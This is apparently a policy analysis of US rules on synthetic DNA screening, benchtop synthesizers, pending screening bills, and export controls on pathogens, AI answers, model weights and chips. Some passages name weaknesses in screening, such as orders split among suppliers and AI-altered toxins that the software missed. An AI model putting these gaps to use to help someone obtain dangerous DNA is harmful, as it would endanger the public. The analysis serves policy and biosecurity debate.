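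The minimum length lets someone split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, each of which sees only its own orders. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raises this objection to the new policy in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* describes a tool from Ben-Gurion University for the simpler case, in which all the pieces are in one order. The tool assesses the order as a whole, and in the researchers' test data it detected every disguised order with no false alarms. Real orders are more varied than a test set, though, and a tool run by one supplier can't check orders placed with another.

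Screening orders across suppliers would require the suppliers to share information about their customers' orders. Many customers are drug companies whose sequences are trade secrets, so these companies would want strict limits on who could see the information.

A buyer who divides an order must also join the pieces, a task that most of the novices in Active Site's trial failed. The gap is therefore more useful to a trained scientist than to a beginner, at least until AI models give better advice on cloning.

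### From an honour system to a funding condition

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought parts of the smallpox genome by mail order, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts. Private groups were already developing screening software for suppliers that wanted it. Several companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen sequences and customers under a common protocol. Gammack calls the protocol useful but "largely an honor system", because the members can only ask one another to comply.

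*Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for voluntary industry standards encouraged by the government, because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves on. The argument about speed has held up fairly well, since the government has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for screening rules, but suppliers can choose not to follow voluntary standards.

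In October 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the first federal guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which covered only double-stranded DNA. HHS replaced it with *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which extended the recommendations to other synthetic DNA and RNA, and to users as well as suppliers. The new guidance advised suppliers to keep checking for sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and to expand screening over time to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

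Neither document was compulsory. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a firmer version, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released on 29 April 2024. It required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that declared they followed its screening rules.

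| | Force | Products covered | How a buyer knows the supplier screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | Double-stranded DNA | No federal system |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers | No federal system |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal funding | DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers | The supplier's own declaration |
| 2026 policy | Condition of federal funding | DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers | A government list, with tests of the screening software |

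According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, suppliers' duties under the framework began on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for a way to enforce the rules, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

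It is unclear how much of the framework survived in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the administration "nixed" it. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. The framework gave suppliers until 13 October 2026 to start detecting sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still treated the deadline as real and noted that the promised guidance had not appeared. The White House replaced the framework about three weeks after the deadline passed.

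### What the 2026 policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) keeps the funding condition but changes who decides whether a supplier is screening properly. The fullest public account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

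NIST, the federal standards agency, will write the screening standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test "screeners", the services that compare orders with the list. A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years.

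Suppliers that meet these conditions become "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that HHS will publish a list of them in coordination with the Agriculture Department. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding, including a subcontractor on a grant, will have to buy from suppliers on that list. A maker, a manufacturer and a reseller can divide the duties, so a company that only resells DNA may not need its own screening department.

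Under the old system, each supplier chose its own software, so two suppliers could reach opposite conclusions about the same gene. A shared list and algorithm should make this less common. They also let the government fix flaws centrally. Microsoft had to arrange the fix for AI-redesigned toxins privately with the vendors, but NIST could in future change the standard and retest every screener against it. However, a mistake in the shared list would affect all the listed suppliers at once, whereas under the old system one company's software might have caught what another's missed.

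The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve. NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures, which will largely determine whether the reports are useful. If screeners have to report every flag before anyone has reviewed it, investigators will receive many reports about harmless genes. Waiting for the review would produce fewer and better reports, but might give a dangerous customer time to try another supplier.

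Central reporting could help a little with detecting orders divided among suppliers, because the FBI could compare flags from different companies. A screener that serves many suppliers would see more, but the detailed rules would determine whether it may combine their orders.

### Machines that refuse a job

Benchtop synthesizers need their own rule because their owners can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The 2024 framework made manufacturers check who was buying a machine, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* notes that the framework would have added sequence screening in October 2026. The new policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It permits limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

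This is probably the policy's most ambitious technical requirement. A machine can only run a job or stop, so it cannot ask the customer about an odd sequence as a supplier's reviewer can. It also sits in its owner's laboratory, where the owner may have plenty of time to tamper with it. The offline exception is reasonable because some laboratories work on secure networks, but it means the machine must enforce the rule without outside help.

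The requirement also applies only to new machines. According to 王, Gronvall told *Science* that many synthesizers already in use could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them. Older machines will matter less as they wear out, but the policy sets no date by which they must be retired.

### Penalties and the timetable

Violators face much the same penalties as under the July policy on dangerous research, including up to five years without federal funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance relevant to the government's payment decisions for the purposes of the False Claims Act, which covers false statements only if they are material to such decisions. A university that certified its compliance while knowingly buying from an unlisted supplier could therefore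 face a fraud claim.

These penalties give universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. A large university may have hundreds of laboratories that order DNA on their own accounts, and any one that forgets to check the list could put the others' grants at risk.

The penalties affect suppliers less directly. A supplier that takes no federal money has no grant to lose, so its main risk is presumably being removed from the list and losing the customers who must buy from listed companies. That threat is much more serious for a company that sells mostly to universities than for one that sells mostly to private firms.

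The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they will take full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after Trump's order. The purchasing deadlines had not arrived by the end of November 2026. Until they do, most orders still depend on voluntary screening. The 2023 guidance also remains in place for now, because the new policy will replace the relevant parts only when it is fully implemented.

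### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

The policy does not cover people who buy DNA with private money, including self-financed attackers, whom the rules are partly meant to stop. According to NTI, the text calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders" but provides no way to achieve this.

Private buyers may still benefit if suppliers screen everyone. Esvelt hopes they will, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers has practical reasons to screen everyone, since running two systems costs money and a mistake about who has federal funding could be expensive. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and for these suppliers he is probably right.

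Suppliers that sell only to private customers gain nothing from the list. They would have to pay for screening, and competitors that skip it could undercut them. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. The funding condition protects responsible suppliers from that competition when they sell to universities, but not when they sell to privately financed start-ups.

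It also isn't enough for most suppliers to screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, barely meeting both targets would leave about 28% of suppliers that don't screen or miss the sequence. Partly for this reason, the funder also wants policies that keep a bad actor from easily finding out which suppliers are lax.

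A public list of certified suppliers partly conflicts with that aim. Honest buyers need the list to comply, but anyone can see which companies are missing from it. Some unlisted companies may still screen well. The secrecy would matter much less if every supplier had to screen.

### Foreign suppliers

China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. This is a share of companies, not of the DNA sold, so it may overstate or understate China's part in the market. Either way, an American rule can't require a foreign company to screen an order from a foreign customer, and a private American buyer could try to order from abroad. (Export controls on synthesizers deal with machines leaving the United States, which is a separate problem.)

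Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty. A European company that sells to American universities would have good reason to seek a place on the list, but a supplier with few American customers would have much less. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures, which could cover some of the suppliers that don't depend on American customers. ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the AI talks between Washington and Beijing, arguing that screening is relatively easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers.

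Screening also has a broader limit because, as Gronvall notes, people can modify pathogens by many methods that don't require making DNA from scratch. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin. The Congressional Research Service points out that the policy also places its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

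### NIST's budget and the next president

Almost everything in the policy depends on NIST finishing its work. Screeners can't be verified without standards, and without verified screeners no company can qualify for the list from which universities must buy. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy says that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If the list is empty or very short in October 2027, officials would almost certainly delay the rule rather than make it difficult for laboratories to buy ordinary DNA.

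NIST already works with industry on screening standards and on the risks from AI design tools, and Hopkins describes its screening benchmarks as maturing. But the list will always need maintenance, because biologists keep discovering what genes do and AI tools keep producing sequences that resemble nothing in the databases. If NIST lacked the staff to update its standards, they would gradually lose their value.

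A later president could also revise or revoke the policy, which calls for a review at least every four years. Before it appeared, *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the commercial incentive to screen. Suppliers have already faced such a change once, when the White House ordered a framework replaced nine days after their duties under it began. A company deciding whether to pay for new screening software in 2027 has to consider whether the rule will outlast the president who issued it. A statute would be much harder to undo, which is one reason major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market. S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House aim to do this.

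## Bills to make DNA screening compulsory

A statute could require suppliers to screen orders regardless of who pays for the DNA. A two-page briefing by ARI (2026) reports that researchers testing suppliers found several American companies that would ship fragments of select agent viruses to home addresses without asking the customer any questions. A buyer would still have to assemble the fragments, but suppliers could easily ask customers who they are.

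Congress has considered such a rule before. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security Applauds the Introduction of 2 Critical Bills* describes the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey led in 2023. The bill would have required suppliers to screen both orders and customers, under regulations written by the health department. The House version got no further than a subcommittee, according to Congress Docket.

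### What S. 3741 would require

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January 2026 and announced it six days later. The bill covers anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States. It also covers companies that make and sell synthesis equipment in the country, including benchtop machines. The supplier's location doesn't matter.

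The bill may still not cover some sellers. A company that only resells DNA doesn't "synthesize" it, and the definition mentions resellers only in connection with equipment. An American company that sold only to foreign customers would also fall outside the definition. The bill doesn't specify whether a supplier with customers both in the United States and abroad must screen its exports.

The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to write the regulations and would have to review them at least every two years. It would first draw up a list of sequences of concern with other agencies, industry and academics, and suppliers would have to screen for everything on it. Members of the public could propose changes confidentially, and officials could use a fast procedure to add a sequence provisionally. The bill sets no minimum length, so Commerce could keep the 50 nucleotides in the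 November 2026 policy or choose another figure.

Suppliers would also have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. They could offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip the customer check for products that are clearly harmless. They could ask the government for help with ambiguous screening results.

The bill is also meant to catch buyers who split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Each supplier's system must be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared mechanism without compromising customers' privacy. A critical post, *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, calls this mechanism legally optional because the text says it "may be maintained by the Secretary or an independent organization". That is probably a misreading, since the "may" concerns who runs the mechanism, and an earlier "shall" requires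 suppliers' protocols to be able to use it. But the bill has a related weakness, because it doesn't directly order anyone to build the mechanism, and suppliers that are able to submit information don't necessarily have to.

Commerce would set up a system to check compliance through audits and surprise tests, which could include undercover orders. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could lose its certified status if it didn't. NIST would develop the technical standards and test the screening methods.

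The Attorney General could sue violators. A court could order a supplier to stop, or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company, with both limits rising with inflation. The bill doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each unscreened order or to all of a supplier's violations together. If it applies to the total, a large company might find the damages affordable and worry more about a court order.

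The enforcement clause also contains a drafting error. It refers to a grace period in subsection (a)(5)(C), which doesn't exist, instead of the one in (a)(5)(B). Congress can easily correct this before passage, and the dismissed ricin charge in Georgia is a good reason to do so.

S. 3741 is less specific than the November policy in three respects. It does not explicitly require records to be kept for a set period, suspicious orders to be reported to the FBI, or benchtop synthesizers to refuse unauthorised jobs. Commerce might be able to add these requirements by regulation, but it could choose not to.

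### The sandbox and the wider review

Within a year of enactment, NIST would also have to create a "governance sandbox", a secure setting for testing biosecurity tools and different ways of regulating biotechnology. Outside experts would take part, and NIST would report each year on any promising approaches. Participants would get no exemption from existing law.

The White House science office would have 90 days to assess federal biosafety and biosecurity oversight and draw up a plan to improve it. The assessment would examine which agency holds each power, whether it uses that power well, and where powers overlap or are missing. Within another 90 days the office would have to start carrying out the plan and tell Congress whether to merge any of these powers, perhaps in a new agency. Evans and colleagues trace this part of the bill partly to a recommendation by the National Security Commission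 on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it. The bill calls DNA screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy.

### The House bill

Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 10197, a House bill with the same short name, on 31 August 2026, according to Targeted News Service. NTI calls both bills bipartisan, sees strengths in each and wants their sponsors and the committee leaders to combine them.

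| | S. 3741 | H.R. 10197 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Tom Cotton (Republican, Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) | August Pfluger (Republican, Texas) |
| Introduced | 29 January 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Committee | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | House Energy and Commerce |
| Official purpose | To require Commerce to regulate "to improve nucleic acid synthesis security" | To improve that security "in interstate and foreign commerce" |

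H.R. 10197 may apply more broadly than the Senate bill. Its official purpose, as given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*, mentions "foreign commerce," which could include American suppliers' sales abroad, and the Senate bill doesn't clearly cover those. But the phrase might only mean imports, and it appears in the bill's title, which creates no duties.

### A start-up's order under each set of rules

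Suppose a start-up financed by private investors orders a gene that matches a sequence of concern. Its supplier sells only to private companies.

Under the November policy, neither company has to check the order, because the start-up takes no federal life-sciences money and the supplier has no customers who do. The supplier could screen the order voluntarily, but it could also make and ship the gene without checking the sequence, and the FBI would then receive no report. The laws on weapons and select agents would still apply to the start-up, but investigators might have no reason to look into it.

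Once Commerce's regulations under S. 3741 took effect, the same supplier would have to screen the order because it sells to a customer in the United States. After finding the match, the supplier would look more closely at the start-up, which might be too new to have the record of legitimacy that qualifies a customer for a faster review. If the start-up could show that it was making a vaccine, the supplier would probably fill the order after a delay. If the start-up's explanation made no sense, the supplier should refuse, although the bill lets Commerce decide exactly when a supplier must refuse.

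If the supplier shipped the gene without checking, an audit or a surprise test might expose it. This supplier would lose few sales if it lost its certified status, because only customers with federal money have to buy from compliant suppliers. The rule would therefore depend on the threat of a lawsuit to be effective here.

NTI describes both bills as protecting against misuse by buyers outside the federal funding system, so H.R. 10197 would presumably also require the supplier to screen the order. How well that worked would depend on the same details, especially who tests the supplier's screening and what happens when it fails.

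### Who supports a compulsory rule

The best-known appeal is an open letter to Congress published on 3 June 2026. It had 69 signatories, according to the biotechnology commission's newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to Particle.news' *AI CEOs Urge Congress to Mandate Screening and Records for Synthetic DNA*. The signatories asked Congress to make every American seller of synthetic DNA and RNA screen its orders, verify its customers and keep records. S. 3741 doesn't explicitly require sellers to keep records.

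HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026) calls screening a rare point of consensus, seen as both pro-AI and pro-safety. AI executives have an obvious reason to like it, since the duties would fall on another industry. That doesn't make them wrong, but their support is little evidence of whether they would accept a rule that applied to their own models.

Support from DNA suppliers is more telling, because they would have to do the screening. Executives from Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and Gammack writes that responsible suppliers want enforceable rules with real consequences. These suppliers also have a commercial motive, because competitors undercut them by not screening, but it fits the public interest fairly well, since a dangerous customer would look for those same competitors.

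Biosecurity groups largely agree. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised S. 3741 for practical standards that many leading American firms already follow, while the Federation of American Scientists was more interested in the wider review. Pannu (2025) told a House hearing in December 2025 that Congress should regulate gene synthesis, one of five recommendations on AI and biology.

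California might act before Congress. Its Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state, but Gammack prefers a national rule because differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. S. 3741 wouldn't necessarily prevent such differences. It specifies which federal guidelines it would replace but not whether it would preempt state law, so a state could probably still add stricter requirements that didn't conflict with it.

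### Costs and foreign competition

Compulsory screening would be hardest on small suppliers. They would need screening software, someone qualified to review the results and time for audits, and would have to spread those costs over fewer orders than a large company. S. 3741 neither exempts small suppliers nor sets aside money to help them. An exemption would defeat the purpose of screening, since a dangerous buyer could choose an exempt company.

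Shared screening services are a better answer. Free tools already exist, including SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, which the nonprofit IBBIS maintains. Hopkins also recommends expanding the American industry of independent screening companies, so that small suppliers could buy screening instead of building their own departments. Government help with ambiguous orders could save suppliers some staff time, if Commerce has the people to provide it.

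Some customers might also turn to foreign suppliers that were cheaper or asked fewer questions. S. 3741 deals with this by covering foreign companies that sell to people in the United States. An article in the Washington Examiner in February 2026 argued that economic and security interests align on screening. The bill's approach is good on paper, because Chinese and American suppliers would have the same duties towards American customers, but enforcement would be less equal. An American court may struggle to collect damages from a company with no property in the United States, and the bill gives customs officers no new power to stop unscreened parcels.

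NTI wants a combined bill to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, which would make it harder for an attacker abroad to buy American DNA. But a foreign competitor with no American customers could go on selling without checks, and might take business from American suppliers. Exempting exports would avoid that disadvantage but leave a gap in security. The choice would be easier if the measures now under way in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand became binding too.

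### Who writes the standards, and how fast

Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules serve the industry. Large suppliers support compulsory screening and would probably advise Commerce on the list. They could press for requirements that suit their existing systems but are expensive for a new company to meet.

ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help prevent regulatory capture. The argument has some merit, because suppliers already write the industry's protocol themselves, and a federal regulation would at least let outsiders comment. But the design of the test matters more than who takes part in writing the rules. Hopkins wants to build on NIST's benchmarks, which are based on what a screening system can do. A new company using free software could pass a test of whether it catches dangerous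 sequences, but it might fail one that required a particular product or a large compliance department.

Critics also have good evidence that standards could fall behind AI design. In the Microsoft-led study, the screening software often missed AI-altered toxins until the vendors updated it. S. 3741 requires suppliers to screen for sequences on a list, and a new AI-designed protein may resemble nothing on it. The bill addresses this through the fast procedure for provisional additions to the list, NIST research on models that predict what a sequence does, and the review every two years. A two-year interval is slow for this field, in which the AI-designed phages and the Microsoft study both appeared within about seven months of the National Academies' 2025 report on what such tools could do.

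The critical post on the bill recommends dedicated funding for AI tools that assess the risk of unfamiliar sequences. NTI proposes that NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Both proposals would improve the bill, but neither is a reason to prefer the voluntary system, which can also miss such sequences and lets suppliers skip screening altogether.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists referral to committee as the Senate bill's last step, and PolicySoup lists the same for the House bill. On 12 November 2026, NTI described both as still awaiting action. It hoped for a combined law early in the next Congress, which suggests it didn't expect one before the current bills lapse on 3 January. It is unclear whether the annual defence bill will include any part of them.

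Cotton is the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026), so the Senate bill has had an influential sponsor. But Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a new version will need support from their committee chairs.

A narrower bill has made more progress. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* reports that the House passed H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, in July 2026. Under the text in the U.S. Congress record, NIST would research ways to make screening more accurate and to protect databases of dangerous sequences. The bill supports voluntary standards and would not require any supplier to screen, but it would give a statutory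 basis to some of the NIST work on which the November policy depends. The Senate would also have to pass it before 3 January.

Even if the new Congress passed the text of S. 3741 in March 2027, Commerce's regulations would not be due until March 2028, five months after the November policy takes full effect, and private orders would remain outside the rules in the meantime. The two systems might then overlap, because S. 3741 replaces only voluntary federal guidelines and the November policy is a condition of funding. A supplier that sold to both universities and private companies could need two certifications for the same DNA unless Commerce adopted NIST's existing tests and list.

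## Export controls on pathogens, equipment and AI models

The Senate bill on DNA screening doesn't clearly cover orders that American suppliers ship abroad. Export law already covers some of these orders, along with pathogens, laboratory machines and technical information. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. A wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

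### Item, destination, recipient and use

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry gives the government's reasons for controlling it. A country chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons. The exporter then checks the recipient against lists of restricted parties. Even an unlisted item, such as an ordinary laboratory freezer, can need a licence if the exporter knows it will be used in a weapons programme.

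These entries matter most for AI-assisted biology:

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1C351 | Listed pathogens and toxins that harm people or animals |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and modified organisms that carry certain genes from listed agents |
| 2B352 | Laboratory equipment, including automated synthesizers designed to make continuous DNA or RNA longer than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5% |
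| 2D352 | Software for those synthesizers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data |
| 1E001 | Technology for developing or producing listed materials, including the pathogens and genetic elements above |

The entry for genetic elements includes chemically synthesized DNA, so a supplier may need a licence to ship a gene from a listed virus even if no virus was used to make it. Many benchtop synthesizers fall outside the synthesizer entry because they make only short pieces of DNA.

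An American company that makes a synthesizer meeting the specification can sell it to a British university without a licence under the biological controls, but needs a licence to sell it to a university in Vietnam. The company would also need a licence for the British sale if it knew that the buyer was working on a weapon, and the Commerce Department would almost certainly refuse it.

Britain gets easier treatment because it belongs to the Australia Group, an informal association of more than 40 governments that keep common lists of chemical and biological goods to control. The group first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients from Western companies. No treaty binds its members, and each government decides its own licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export administration regulations* brought American policy into line with the group's guidelines.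 Exporters had needed a licence to send listed equipment and related technology to certain countries of concern, and the rule extended that requirement to every country outside the group.

The common lists help because a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another. But China and Russia aren't members, and the lists, like the select agent list, lag behind the science. For example, the group agreed to control synthesizer software in 2021, several years after it agreed to control the synthesizers.

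### Rules based on knowledge

Export law deals with unlisted items mainly through end-use controls, which depend on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence to export any item under the Bureau's jurisdiction if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, produce or stockpile biological weapons. This control has applied to every destination since the Bureau's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005). A similar control covers nuclear explosives.

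"Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from evidence that a company deliberately avoided the facts. Commerce can also impose civil fines without proving that the violation was wilful. An export case may therefore be easier to bring than a prosecution for teaching someone to make a weapon.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also directed the president to control what Americans do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, even if they export nothing. The resulting regulation, eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, requires a licence before a US person "supports" a biological weapons effort anywhere in the world. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the effort. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents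 and companies, and anyone in the United States. The Commerce Department must refuse a licence if the support would contribute materially to the effort.

The weapons ban apparently applies even to help that uses only public information. The regulation's exclusion for published information and basic research limits only some restrictions on chip-making, according to its text. An American virologist who knowingly advised a foreign weapons programme could therefore break the law by explaining published papers.

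Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States (a deemed export) legally counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a company in Boston showed a visiting researcher from China an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin, it might need the same licence as for emailing the method to China. US permanent residents and refugees are exempt. Most university biology is also exempt, because the regulations exclude ordinary teaching and research that scientists intend to publish.

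### A model's answer as "technology"

The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities. It can take any form, including a conversation, so a chatbot's answer could qualify. But the entries cover only information specific to the controlled item. An unpublished procedure for producing a listed toxin might count, while an explanation of sterile technique probably would not, since biology students commonly learn it.

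The larger obstacle is the exclusion for published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. Making them available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. An AI model's answer that restates a journal article is not controlled technology, even if the user would never have found or understood the article alone. The control on technology therefore does not cover help with finding sources, which seemed to matter so much in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

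An answer that contains something new is harder to classify. A model might combine several papers into a procedure that none of them describes, or correct an error that the user couldn't fix. The exclusion covers subscriptions to published information that are open to everyone, and a private reply to one person hasn't been published in any ordinary sense. One could still argue that anything a public chatbot will tell any subscriber is already available to the public. Commerce does not appear to have issued a rule on the question, and a developer would struggle to apply one because it can't readily tell which parts of an answer came from public sources.

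The exclusion covers most open-weight models, including open biological design tools such as Evo 2. If a developer posts a model's weights where anyone can download and share them, the weights are published and no longer subject to the regulations. A developer that prohibited users from sharing the weights would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

The entry for synthesizer software comes closest to covering AI-assisted biology directly. A design tool that produces only a file probably falls outside it, because the entry covers software for particular machines. An AI agent that designs a gene and then runs a listed synthesizer to make it could fall within the entry if its developer built it for that purpose and hasn't published it.

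### The exporter when a foreign user asks

If a user abroad asks a model running in Virginia a question and the answer contains controlled technology, sending that answer is an export. The developer is the most obvious exporter because its model generated the answer and its servers sent it. The developer hasn't exported the model itself, because the weights stay in Virginia. If a start-up had built its product on the developer's model, either company might be the exporter.

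The Commerce Department's older advice on cloud computing suggests that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover chatbot services, but it fits chatbots poorly. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". The reasoning was that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. That makes sense for a company that rents out computers and leaves the customer to supply the software, but a chatbot company sends the customer text that its own system has produced.

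If the same user were a foreign national living in Virginia, the answer could be a deemed export. The developer might know the user's billing address but probably not their citizenship. It also couldn't apply for a licence in time, since neither the developer nor the user knows in advance what the model will answer. The practical way to comply is to make the model refuse such requests from everyone, which the leading developers already try to do for their own reasons.

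The rules on knowing support are clearer. If a developer's staff learned from a foreign user's conversations that he was building a biological weapon, the developer would need a licence to keep serving him, even if the answers contained only textbook information. Like criminal law, these rules do not require the company to monitor its users.

### The rise and fall of the control on model weights

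Commerce once tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips but also created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Commerce considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes.

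The rule restricted who could hold a copy of the model, so a foreign user could still have asked the model questions. It also covered less obvious ways for weights to leave the country. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, American cloud companies were to treat it as a warning sign if a foreign firm's US subsidiary wanted help training an advanced model and then took the weights.

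Training compute was a poor guide to biological danger. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fiftieth of the rule's threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even if its developers had kept the weights private.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months, until an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. Commerce also removed a related provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's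 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

No other entry for model weights appears to have replaced it. A developer can now generally send a closed model to a data centre abroad without a licence for the weights, unless the destination is under embargo, the recipient is a restricted party or the developer knows of a prohibited use.

### Chips and rented computing power

Since the weights rule ended, Commerce has concentrated on the hardware that trains and runs models. On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau warned that access to advanced chips for training AI could enable weapons of mass destruction in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New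 Guidance* explains that a company may need a licence if it knows that the resulting model will be used for such weapons or military intelligence. According to Mondaq, supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for firms from those places was a "red flag", a sign that the supplier should investigate further. Commerce could add a foreign company that trained such a model to its list of restricted parties.

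This guidance applied existing end-use controls to AI but did not ban the training itself. Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently still rent time on them elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Southeast Asian countries became leading importers.

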